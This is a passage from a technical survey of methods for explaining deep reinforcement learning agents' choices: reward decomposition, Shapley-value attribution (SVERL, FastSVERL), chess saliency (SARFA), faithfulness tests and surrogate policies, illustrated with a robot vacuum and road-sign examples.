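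In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) first tried to explain trained agents by using an existing algorithm to divide their past behaviour into skills, but these skills were less coherent than the ones he labelled by hand. He concluded that it is difficult to confirm whether information extracted this way accurately reflects the agent's own decision-making, and he therefore turned to changing the agent itself.

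Towers later asked 100 people to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, when guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanations included summaries of TRD's expected rewards, written by a language model, and videos of what the agent had done after similar past decisions. Both belong to a group of explanations that worked significantly better than the two standard methods in the comparison. The videos are not formally linked to the agent's scores, so an explanation does not have to be sound to help people recognise what an agent is trying to do. Explaining a particular preference is a harder test, especially when the agent is mistaken.

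### Predicting what a finished policy will do

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* also splits the future into steps, but it uses separate predictors that describe a finished policy without changing the agent. They predict the outcome at each step, which can be a reward or an event. If the reward is a weighted sum of several types, the method can predict each type at each step, producing a table of reward types by time step.

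Each prediction for an event is the probability that the event will happen at a given step. If the original vacuum cleaner cleans first, the correct prediction for getting stranded at the second step is 0.2. This is easier to understand than the discounted GVF of 0.18, and it includes the possibility of stranding, which a single most probable path would leave out.

When the outcomes are rewards, their discounted sum is the policy's true value minus any discounted reward after the last predicted step. That remainder can be large. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the discount factor is 0.99, its value is 100, but the first 100 steps account for only about 63. TRD includes the remainder as the last entry in its list, so its total always covers all future reward.

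Even with a very long horizon, the predictions do not have to add up to the agent's score. If the predictors for the agent at the fork were trained after the chest was emptied, they would correctly predict a reward of 0 at every step after going left, while the agent's score would still be 9. These predictions therefore have the same limitation as a simulation.

An engineer who built the agent with TRD from the start could use both methods. The agent's own list would show an expected reward of 0 on the first step and 9 on the second, while the separate predictors would show 0 on both. The agent's list explains why it goes left, and subtracting the predictors' values from it shows that the mistake is about the second step, when the agent opens the chest.

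## Attributing a preference to what the agent observes

State features, such as the robot vacuum's battery reading, are the same for every action, so there is no difference to multiply by a weight. To measure how much the reading matters, a method has to compare what the agent does with the reading to what it would do without it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes this comparison using the *Shapley value*, a rule for sharing credit that Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. The paper's framework is called SVERL.

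### Sharing credit among features

Suppose a parliament has 100 seats. Parties A and B have 49 each and party C has two. No party has a majority alone, but any two do. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

For an agent, the features of the state take the place of the parties. Let v(C) be the quantity to explain when the agent knows only the features in the set C. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

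φ_i = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum covers every set C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The contribution is therefore the average change in v when feature i becomes known, over all the orders in which the features can be revealed.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

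- *Efficiency:* the contributions add up to the difference between v with all features known and v with none known.
- *Linearity:* the contributions to a weighted sum of two quantities are the same weighted sum of the contributions to each.
- *Symmetry:* two features get equal contributions if adding either one to any set without them changes v equally.
- *Nullity:* a feature gets zero if adding it never changes v.

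Beechey and colleagues are not quite right that nullity follows from the other three axioms. Dividing the total equally among all the features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives credit even to a feature that changes nothing.

The axioms determine the contributions only after someone has chosen v. Choosing v requires deciding which quantity to explain and what the agent would do without a feature, and either decision can completely change the contributions.

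### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

SVERL can explain three quantities. *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes a given action. *Outcome* is the agent's expected return (total discounted reward) if it acts without the hidden features whenever it is in the state being explained, but sees all features in every other state. *Prediction* is an estimate of the return that the agent or an observer makes using only the features that are not hidden. Hiding a feature can change this estimate, but it doesn't change how the agent acts.

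In Beechey and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car follows both and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and arriving adds 10. Without discounting, the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route. Turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the trip with a return of −1.

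The car passes each sign once per trip. If it observed neither feature, it could be at either junction, so it would turn each way half the time. Either feature alone identifies the sign.

| Quantity | At least one feature known | Neither known | Contribution of direction | Contribution of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign: probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First sign: outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
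| First sign: prediction | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second sign: probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second sign: outcome | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second sign: prediction | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For example, a car that knows neither feature at the second junction is equally likely to get a return of 9 or −1, so its expected return is 4. Whichever feature it learns first raises this to 9, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each contributes 2.5 on average.

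The behaviour contributions show what information led the car to turn this way. The outcome contributions show what information it needed here to do well. At the first junction it needed none, because both routes are equally good. The prediction contributions show what makes the expected return higher or lower than usual. The first sign lowers the estimate because it shows that the car is still far away, but being far away is not a reason to turn right.

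Explaining an agent's prediction can fail to explain its move, as an example from Tic-Tac-Toe shows. An agent plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is always 0. In one position, the opponent has two squares in a line and the agent must block the third. The prediction contributions of all nine squares are zero, because no square changes the expected return. The outcome contributions are highest for the opponent's two squares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose.

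Observing more can lower an agent's expected return. In a small grid that Beechey and colleagues use, an agent in one square should go north, and its return from there is 7. If it observes neither coordinate, it goes north six times in seven and its expected return is 6.83. If it observes only its y-coordinate, it might be in a neighbouring square where east is best, so it goes north two times in three and its expected return falls to 6.5. The y-coordinate therefore has a negative outcome contribution.

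### What earlier studies mixed up

Many earlier studies explained agents with SHAP, a popular software package for estimating Shapley values. Some applied it to the agent's value function, which explains a prediction. Beechey and colleagues warn that treating the results as reasons for the agent's behaviour can be misleading. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), gives the example of a grid where going north is best in all four squares. Going north has an action value of 8 in the bottom two squares and 9 in the top two, so in a bottom square the y-coordinate contributes −0.5 to that value. But knowing the y-coordinate cannot affect the agent's choice, because the agent always goes north.

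Other studies applied SHAP to the number representing the chosen action. This makes sense for a continuous action such as how hard to brake, but not for a list of separate actions. If 1 means left, 2 means stop and 3 means right, an agent that goes left half the time and right half the time has an average action of 2, or "stop". SVERL avoids this problem by explaining the probability of each action. At least one earlier study also explained probabilities, but it didn't specify which states it averaged over. According to Beechey and colleagues, none of the earlier studies explained outcomes.

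Even the right quantity can be misinterpreted. In a taxi task in the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the x- and y-coordinates, but still found a way to explain the swapped values by considering only some of the sets of features. They corrected this in 2025.

*BXRL* (2026) extends the outcome method from return to other measures of an agent's behaviour. It also points out that the original method can assign zero to a feature that is central to how the environment works, if knowing that feature does not help the agent choose.

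### What replaces a hidden feature

A policy normally needs every feature as input, so hiding a feature means replacing its value. The *conditional* method averages the agent's behaviour over visited states that match the known features. The *marginal* method keeps the known features and fills in the hidden ones from randomly chosen visited states, even if the combination makes no sense.

The road-sign table uses the conditional method. Suppose the car's software reads the direction and ignores the distance. At the first sign, the conditional method still gives each feature 0.25 for turning right, because an observer could work out from the distance alone which way the car will turn. With the marginal method, hiding the distance changes nothing. Hiding the direction makes the car turn right half the time, because half of the replacement directions point left. The direction therefore gets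 the full 0.5 and the distance gets zero.

Now suppose another car reads only the distance. It makes the same turns at both signs, so the conditional contributions do not change. The marginal ones are reversed, with 0.5 for distance and zero for direction. The conditional method depends only on what an agent does in the states it visits, so it cannot show which of two matching inputs the agent uses. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if mud covered the distance on the sign needs the marginal method.

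The drawback of the marginal method is that it tests the car on signs that do not exist, such as one that points left and shows 10 miles. A network may respond to such signs in arbitrary ways, because it never saw them in training. This is the main reason Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method. They also argue that unused features are rare in practice, since networks tend to use every input to some degree. But even if a network uses every input, the conditional method could still give half the credit to one with a tiny effect.

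Researchers who explain other kinds of models disagree about this too. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that the marginal method is the right way to remove a feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both the marginal and conditional methods, because the conditional method needs another model of how the features are related and the marginal method uses unrealistic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper state which method it uses, and considers the marginal method the natural choice for debugging.

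The names can be confusing. Many papers call the marginal method "interventional" because it changes the model's inputs directly, but it ignores any effect that one feature has on another in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" for a method that includes those effects. If cold weather drains the vacuum cleaner's battery, a causal method could credit the temperature for its effect on the battery reading, even if the robot's network never uses the temperature.

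For explaining a preference, the marginal method comes closer to meeting the requirement that an explanation come from the agent's own computation. Computing both versions is sensible when features are strongly related. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a critic's value estimates. A large difference between the two versions suggests that the credit depends on relationships among the features or on how the agent responds to unrealistic states.

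### The preference gap and its average

None of SVERL's three quantities is exactly the preference gap, but the same method can explain it. Let G(s) = Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b), and let v(C) be the average of G over the visited states that match the known features. With all features known, v is G(s). With none known, it is the average gap over all the states the agent visits, Ḡ. The efficiency axiom then gives

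φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = G(s) − Ḡ

The contributions add up to the gap minus its average, so they are not a sound explanation on their own. Their sum can even have the wrong sign. For example, if the gap is 0.5 and its average is 2, the sum is −1.5, although the agent prefers action a.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner observes only whether its battery is low or half full and whether the floor has light or heavy dirt. It encounters all four combinations equally often, and its gaps in favour of docking over cleaning are as follows:

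| | Light dirt | Heavy dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery | 4 | 2.5 |
| Half-full battery | 1 | 0.5 |

The average gap is 2. With a half-full battery and heavy dirt, the gap is 0.5. Learning the battery level first lowers the expected gap from 2 to 0.75, and learning it after the dirt level lowers the gap from 1.5 to 0.5. The battery's contribution is the average of these two changes, −1.25 and −1, which is −1.125. The same calculation gives −0.375 for the dirt.

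The robot docks in all four situations, and the two negative bars show only that its preference for docking is weaker than usual. A reader who saw just those bars would naturally conclude that it prefers to clean. A chart should therefore include the baseline as a separate bar, so that the reader can recover the preference by adding all three: 2 − 1.125 − 0.375 = 0.5.

The baseline bar accounts for more than the whole gap here, and the chart doesn't explain why. The bar could reflect a high penalty for getting stranded, for example, which a chart of reward types could show.

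Leaving out the baseline can also cause the opposite mistake, making a tie look like a firm preference. At the car's first junction, turning right and turning left are equally good, so the gap is 0. At the second, turning right is worse by 10, so the gap is −10. The baseline is the average gap, −5, so the contributions at the first junction add up to 0 − (−5) = 5 in favour of turning right.

The baseline also depends on which states the agent visits. If the robot moves to a house where its battery is low only 10% of the time, the average gap falls from 2 to 1. When the battery is half full and the dirt is heavy, the contributions now add up to −0.5 instead of −1.5, even though the robot's scores and state are the same. The marginal method has the same baseline, because when every feature is hidden it also draws complete states from those the agent visits.

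We can also remove the offset by filling in hidden features from one chosen state in which the agent is indifferent between a and b. The average is then 0, so the contributions add up exactly to the gap. This gives a narrower explanation, of why the robot prefers docking in the current state but not in the chosen one, and choosing a different indifferent state can change it.

Averaging the contributions over many states does not solve the problem. Beechey and colleagues prove that with the conditional method, every feature's contribution to behaviour or prediction averages exactly zero over the states the agent visits. The same proof applies to the preference gap. In the table, the battery contributes 1.375 and 1.125 when it is low and −1.375 and −1.125 when it is half full. These numbers average to zero, so an engineer who relied on the average would wrongly conclude that the battery does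 not matter.

These explanations do have one advantage over integrated gradients between two actions, in that an engineer can compute one chart per action and subtract any two to compare those actions. By linearity, a feature's contribution to the gap is its contribution to Q̂(s,a) minus its contribution to Q̂(s,b). The contributions for a over b and for b over c therefore add up to those for a over c.

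Explaining the gap between two moves' values also avoids the empty chart in Tic-Tac-Toe. In the position where the agent must block, blocking is worth 0 and any other move is worth −1 because it loses. The gap is 1 here but 0 in positions where both moves lead to a draw, so the contributions cannot all be zero. The designer needs a rule for positions where one of the moves is illegal, such as leaving those positions out of the average.

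### Ignoring changes that affect every action

A *saliency map* marks the parts of a state that matter most to an agent, such as certain squares on a chessboard. A simple way to make one is to remove a piece and see how much the score of the chosen move changes. But removing a player's queen lowers the score of nearly every move, so the queen looks important even when it has nothing to do with the choice.

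Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA to correct this. It first converts the scores in the original state s and the altered state s′ into probabilities with the soft-max formula, and measures the drop in the probability P of the chosen action â:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

If removing the queen lowers every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and Δp is zero. The preference gap doesn't change either, because equal changes to two scores cancel.

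SARFA then reduces the importance of pieces that mainly affect other moves. It calculates soft-max probabilities for the remaining moves alone, before and after the removal, and measures how much they differ with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D, which is zero when they are identical. The final importance combines Δp with K = 1/(1 + D):

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low.

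This second step is poorly suited to explaining a preference between two particular actions. In the main example, the chess program Stockfish moves White's bishop to b6. Removing a black pawn would raise the score of moving the bishop to b4 and leave the score of b6 unchanged. Puri and colleagues therefore consider the pawn irrelevant to the move. But the pawn is an excellent answer to "why b6 and not b4?", because it makes b4 worse.

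Suppose the chosen move scores 2 and two alternatives score 1 each. Removing a pawn raises one alternative to 2, so it ties with the chosen move. Δp is then 0.15, K is 0.90 and S is 0.26. Without the second step (with K equal to 1), S would be 0.27, so the reduction is small here. The reduction grows when the removal changes the other moves' scores more unevenly.

The soft-max step also makes the results depend on the scale of the rewards. With only one alternative action, if removing a feature cuts the gap from 20 to 10, the probability of the chosen action stays above 0.9999 and the feature's importance is almost zero, although half the gap has disappeared. Importance scores also do not add up to the gap, and removing features one at a time can miss overlapping reasons. If a robot has two battery sensors and either one is enough to make it dock, removing just one has no effect, so both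 look unimportant. Calculating Shapley values includes the case where both are missing.

SARFA's maps helped people solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated 1600 to 2000. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps and 57% without any map, and their average time was 67 seconds with the maps and 78 without. For maps based only on the change in the chosen move's score, the results table gives 25%, but the text describes these maps as slightly better than none, so one of the two must be wrong. Separate tests are needed to show whether the maps are faithful to the program.

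### Computing Shapley values for large problems

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion sets. Computing each v also requires averaging over states. Beechey and colleagues describe a small version of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact calculation.

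Sampling is one way to estimate the Shapley value of feature i. For each sample, the computer picks a random order of the features and compares the quantity just before and just after feature i becomes known, using visited states that match the known features. The average difference approaches the Shapley value as the number of samples grows, but the computer has to start again for every state and whenever the policy changes.

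Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FastSVERL, which trains networks to do most of this computation in advance. To explain behaviour, a first network receives a state with some features replaced by an impossible value, such as a battery reading of −1, and learns to predict the probability of each action. Because many states look the same with features missing, its best prediction is the average probability across those states, which is exactly v(C) under the conditional method. A second network learns a contribution for each feature, so that the contributions of the features in any set C add up as closely as possible to v(C) minus the baseline. It can then explain any state in a single step.

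To explain the outcome, FastSVERL also has to learn the return of an agent that lacks some features in one state and sees everything in all other states. A single network learns this for all states and feature sets. To explain a preference gap, an engineer could train the first network on the difference between two scores, as FastSVERL trains it on value estimates to explain predictions.

The contributions predicted by the second network do not add up exactly to the required total, so FastSVERL divides the remaining error equally among all the features. The corrected sum is always right, however wrong the individual contributions are, so it cannot be used to check them. Suppose the correct contributions are 0.5 and 0 and the network predicts 0.4 and 0. The correction changes these predictions to 0.45 and 0.05, which gives some credit to a feature with no effect. The error before the correction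 is therefore the one to report.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states. The average squared error was below 0.01 for all the networks they tested there. Typical errors could still be almost 0.1, which would matter in the road-sign example, where the behaviour contributions are only 0.25. Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate.

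The largest version of the game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second, roughly the same as for versions with 24 and 30 features. Nobody could calculate the exact values, and Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training error here shows only that the second network matches the first. In one position, the agent's recent guesses got most of the credit and the empty rows got almost none, which makes sense but does not prove the numbers are right.

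They also found that the first network may be unnecessary. In the small game, they trained the second network on single randomly chosen states that matched the known features. This halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of v. This approach requires sampling matching states, which is difficult when there are many features or the features are continuous, because the agent may have visited few or no matching states. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the same estimation problem for ordinary prediction models, using networks pretrained on tables of data.

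An explanation can also become outdated while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent and its explanation networks together. When the networks had only one or two updates per agent update, the errors rose sharply as the agent suddenly improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low. When only old experience was available, they gave more weight to actions that the current policy was more likely to take than the policy that produced the data. This reduced the error, but not to the level they reached with new data from the current policy.

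## Tests that change the input, and why they disagree

Anyone with the two scores can check whether an explanation's contributions add up to the preference gap, but many explanations don't give numerical contributions. A saliency map only ranks pixels, and a short list of reasons may name the battery without saying how much it contributed. Researchers usually test such explanations by changing the agent's input and seeing whether its scores change as the explanation implies. They can change the input in many ways, and two sensible tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

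### Two battery sensors and a nearby dock

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures of faithfulness. Each uses a score that increases with the model's support for the output being explained. For an action preference, the natural score is the gap G(x) = Q̂(x,a) − Q̂(x,b), where x is the input. Actions a and b stay fixed throughout the test, even if a changed input would lead the agent to choose a third action.

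Two of the measures apply to a *reason*, R, which is a set of features without numbers:

sufficiency loss = G(x) − G(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = G(x) − G(x with R removed)

A good reason has low sufficiency loss, because it preserves most of the gap on its own, and high comprehensiveness, because removing it shrinks the gap.

Suppose a robot vacuum has two battery sensors and a sensor for the dock. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the battery sensors read "low", and x₃ is 1 when the dock is near. Removing an input sets it to 0. The robot's gap in favour of docking is

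G = 0.6 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

where "x₁ or x₂" is 1 if at least one battery sensor reads "low". All three inputs are now 1, so the gap is 1.

| Reason | Gap with only this kept | Sufficiency loss | Gap with this removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First battery sensor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dock sensor | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The battery sensor is the better reason by sufficiency, and the dock sensor is better by comprehensiveness. One low battery reading is enough to produce most of the gap, but removing it changes nothing because the other sensor still reads "low". Neither result is therefore a measurement error.

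Naming both battery sensors gives a sufficiency loss of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6, which is at least as good as either single reason on both measures. But naming all three inputs gives perfect results of 0 and 1, so these measures favor longer reasons and can only fairly compare reasons of the same length.

### A perfect result for the wrong preference

The third measure, *infidelity*, applies to explanations with weights. If W is the list of weights and I is a change to the input, then

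infidelity = average of [W·I − (G(x) − G(x − I))]²

The weights W give a predicted drop in the gap of W·I, and the actual drop is G(x) − G(x − I). An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was right.

The result depends on which changes the tester makes. In the earlier example where a plan's score was its number of rooms times its thoroughness, the robot preferred plan a, with predictions of (4, 1), to plan b, with (1, 2). A tester can replace plan a's predictions with plan b's, either one at a time or together, and compare the actual drops in the gap with those that integrated gradients and the slopes at plan a predict:

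| Replaced | Actual drop | Drop predicted by integrated gradients | Drop predicted by the slopes at plan a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Thoroughness | −4 | −2.5 | −4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The slopes have an infidelity of 0 when the tester replaces one prediction at a time, but 9 when the tester replaces both together. For integrated gradients, the infidelity falls from 2.25 to 0. An engineer who made only single replacements would therefore choose the slopes, which get the robot's preference backwards.

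An explanation is sound by Lin and colleagues' condition exactly when it has zero infidelity for replacing everything at once. No weights could be right in all three rows, because the drops for the single replacements add up to −1, while the drop for replacing both together is 2.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict at once. They construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20, for which each measure ranks a different one of three explanations first. The explanation with an infidelity of 0 has the worst sufficiency loss (19, against 13 and 14) and the worst comprehensiveness (14, against 15 and 19). Raising an input never lowers this model's score, so the measures can conflict even on a well-behaved model.

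### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues write every test of this kind in the same form:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which changed inputs the tester compares with the original, ℓ is the rule for assessing the model's response to each one, and A combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of the eight show how much the choices vary:

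| Measure | Comparison | Good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Shift the input by a random amount | The weights predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features of a fixed size | Sets with larger total contributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | The score falls | One comparison |
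| Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the top-ranked features | The score changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Remove everything except the named features | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Restore features to a blurred input, top-ranked first | The score recovers quickly | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement and argue for the third. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might be measuring the same thing with different errors, or they might share an incomplete requirement and fill in its details differently. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but giving "battery" as the reason for docking can mean that docking depends on the battery or that the battery is enough for docking. Researchers have to choose a meaning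 before they can check whether the explanation is true.

The battery sensors support this view, because no improvement in measurement would reconcile the two results. But the framework covers only tests that use the model's scores for the original and changed inputs. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge a rival idea, that an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it. This idea is close to the earlier condition that an explanation's weights come from the agent's own computation, which no test in the table can establish.

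Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *DeepFaith*, they prove that one set of importance scores can be the best possible on ten faithfulness measures. The proof assumes that scores exist for which removing a set of features with a higher total importance never has a smaller effect than removing a set with a lower total.

The robot's three sensors have no such scores, because the tests rank the dock sensor and the second battery sensor in contradictory ways. Removing only the dock sensor lowers the gap by 0.4, while removing only the second battery sensor doesn't change it, so the dock sensor would have to score higher. But removing both battery sensors lowers the gap by 0.6, while removing the first battery sensor and the dock sensor lowers it by only 0.4, so the second battery sensor would have to score higher.

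Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce explanations, and it had the best overall results on the ten measures across 12 tasks. This is evidence that a good compromise is often possible, but weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the researchers used the same measures to select the training examples.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

If the general requirement is incomplete, the setting has to justify the remaining choices. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of justification, based on the explanation's form and what it explains, the rules that govern it, and its purpose. They apply these to the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal.

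Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which assign each feature a share of the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The method then lists the features with the largest shares. Their example used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because a refusal notice should show where the application fell short.

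How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting an error in recorded credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting an error in either listed item.

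Ranking the reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If two things are wrong and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each would appear to have no effect. The robot's battery sensors have this same either-or structure.

Shanklin and colleagues also show that the bank's method always gets the highest possible score on one version of faithfulness correlation. The method and that test express the same ranking in two ways, so a perfect score would not be evidence for the method.

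### Which choices an action preference settles

Explaining why the agent chose a and not b requires measuring the difference between the two actions' scores, not just the score of a.

It also establishes that the direction of a change matters. Replacing thoroughness makes the robot prefer plan a more, so thoroughness was a reason against plan a. The prediction gap on important features ignores direction. Replacing thoroughness changes the gap by 4 and replacing rooms changes it by 3, so this measure would count thoroughness as a stronger reason for plan a than rooms.

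When the features are predicted outcomes, the question of why the agent prefers plan a to plan b also determines what to replace them with, since each prediction for plan a can be replaced with the corresponding one for plan b. To check whether the contributions account for the whole gap, the tester has to replace all the predictions together. State features are the same for both actions, so the question does not determine what should replace them.

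Whether to measure the size of the gap or just its direction depends on the explanation. If a reason only has to guarantee the preference, the tester can check whether the gap stays positive when the robot has only that reason's input. The gap is 0.6 with only the first battery sensor and 0.4 with only the dock sensor, so either is enough for the robot to prefer docking. The gap also stays positive when either one is removed, so neither is necessary. Both sensors get the same results on these tests, so the disagreement was only about how much of the gap each accounts for.

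The question does not specify whether a reason should be sufficient or necessary. An owner who wants the robot to stop docking needs to know what to change, so "the first battery sensor" is a poor answer because changing it would have no effect. Someone who only wants to confirm that docking was reasonable may be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

How to aggregate the results also depends on the purpose. Suppose a tester keeps the battery reading and tries 100 combinations of the other inputs. The gap could average 2 even if the robot prefers to clean in ten of them. An average is fine for describing typical behaviour, but a guarantee has to use the smallest gap. Formal proofs that a set of inputs is sufficient give the strictest guarantee, since they cover every combination.

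### From stories about saliency maps to experiments

The early literature on game-playing agents contained few tests of any kind. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further or more direct evidence. Some were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show it was false.

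Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: if objects X are salient, the agent has learned to recognise Y, which results in behaviour Z. They then test the claim by changing the game. Editing pixels can produce images that the game would never draw, so they use Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object and then draws the new image itself.

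Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. In one position, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also be bright around a tunnel elsewhere. They moved the bricks sideways, and separately mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle. The bright area did not follow the tunnel in either case. They produced three kinds of saliency map for each changed state and concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

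The experiment is good evidence against the general claim about tunnels, but it does not show that the original map was wrong. An agent may treat mirrored states differently, and an accurate map would then differ too. Lin and colleagues' explanations differed in this way at the two edges of the Cart Pole track. Filling in the tunnel and checking whether the gap between moving left and moving right changes would test the Breakout map more directly.

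Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, later compared five methods of making these maps. They used DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. Their insertion test starts with an image in which every pixel is black or random, then restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, in the order the map ranks them. If the map is right, the agent's support for its original action should recover quickly. They did not use the reverse test, which removes the top-ranked pixels first, because it resembles the way the five methods make their maps.

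Huber and colleagues ran the test with two scores, the action value and the action's *advantage*, which leaves out the value of the state itself. The methods' results differed considerably between the two scores, so a method that is good at finding what makes a position valuable may be worse at finding what favours one action. The advantage is better for explaining preferences because the difference between two actions' advantages is exactly the preference gap.

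They also tried almost 5,000 parameter settings and kept those that did well on the insertion test for a small set of states. This gives each method a fair chance, but someone who uses the default settings may get worse maps.

### Randomising the agent's weights

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a different kind of check, dating from 2018, that keeps the input the same and changes the network. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and makes a new saliency map after each step. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. In the textbook's example, a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient still showed the clear outline of a bird after randomisation, probably because the outline was already in the photo.

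Huber and colleagues applied this check to their Atari agents. They compared maps using three similarity measures, and also compared each map with an inverted version in case only the signs had changed. Noise Sensitivity depended only weakly on the output layer, which was surprising because Occlusion Sensitivity, a similar but simpler method, depended on it more strongly. They tested two changes to Noise Sensitivity, covering parts of the image in black instead of blurring them and calculating importance from the chosen action, and report that they found a solution.

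In an ordinary DQN, all the actions share the earlier layers, and only the output layer gives them different scores, so randomising that layer scrambles the agent's preferences. If the map stays nearly the same, it may show what the agent detects in the image, but it cannot show why the agent scores one action above another.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence. A method that calculated every contribution correctly and then reversed its sign would also pass, because its maps would change with the weights exactly as much as the correct maps do. But it would show every reason for an action as a reason against it.

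Failing is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task can distort the results, since a network with random weights can still process images in useful ways. If one object stands out in every image, maps for a trained and a random network might both highlight it. On tasks the paper designed to remove this influence, two gradient-based methods did equally well.

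The check does expose a problem with explainers that work without access to the agent. The network that Guo and colleagues trained produces an explanation from the input alone, so if someone randomised the weights of the model being explained, or continued training that model, the network would keep producing the same explanations until it was retrained too.

### Agreement with a simpler policy

Another approach is to explain an agent by fitting a simpler *surrogate policy*, such as a decision tree, that imitates its choices. The usual test is the share of states in which both policies choose the same action:

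agreement = (number of states with the same action) / (number of states tested)

Li, Siddique and Cao used this measure in 2025 for SILVER, a method for agents with two actions. SILVER calculates Shapley values for many states, groups the states by these values, and fits a simple formula to states on the border between groups. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to more actions by running the agent on each border state to see which action it chose. They used one border state for each pair of actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and Road Runner has 18, so the surrogates for these games learned from only 36 and 153 states, respectively.

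Surrogates that agreed with their agents more often did not always play better. In Ms. Pac-Man, one surrogate agreed with its agent in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. In Road Runner, another agreed with its agent in only 54.7% of states but outperformed it.

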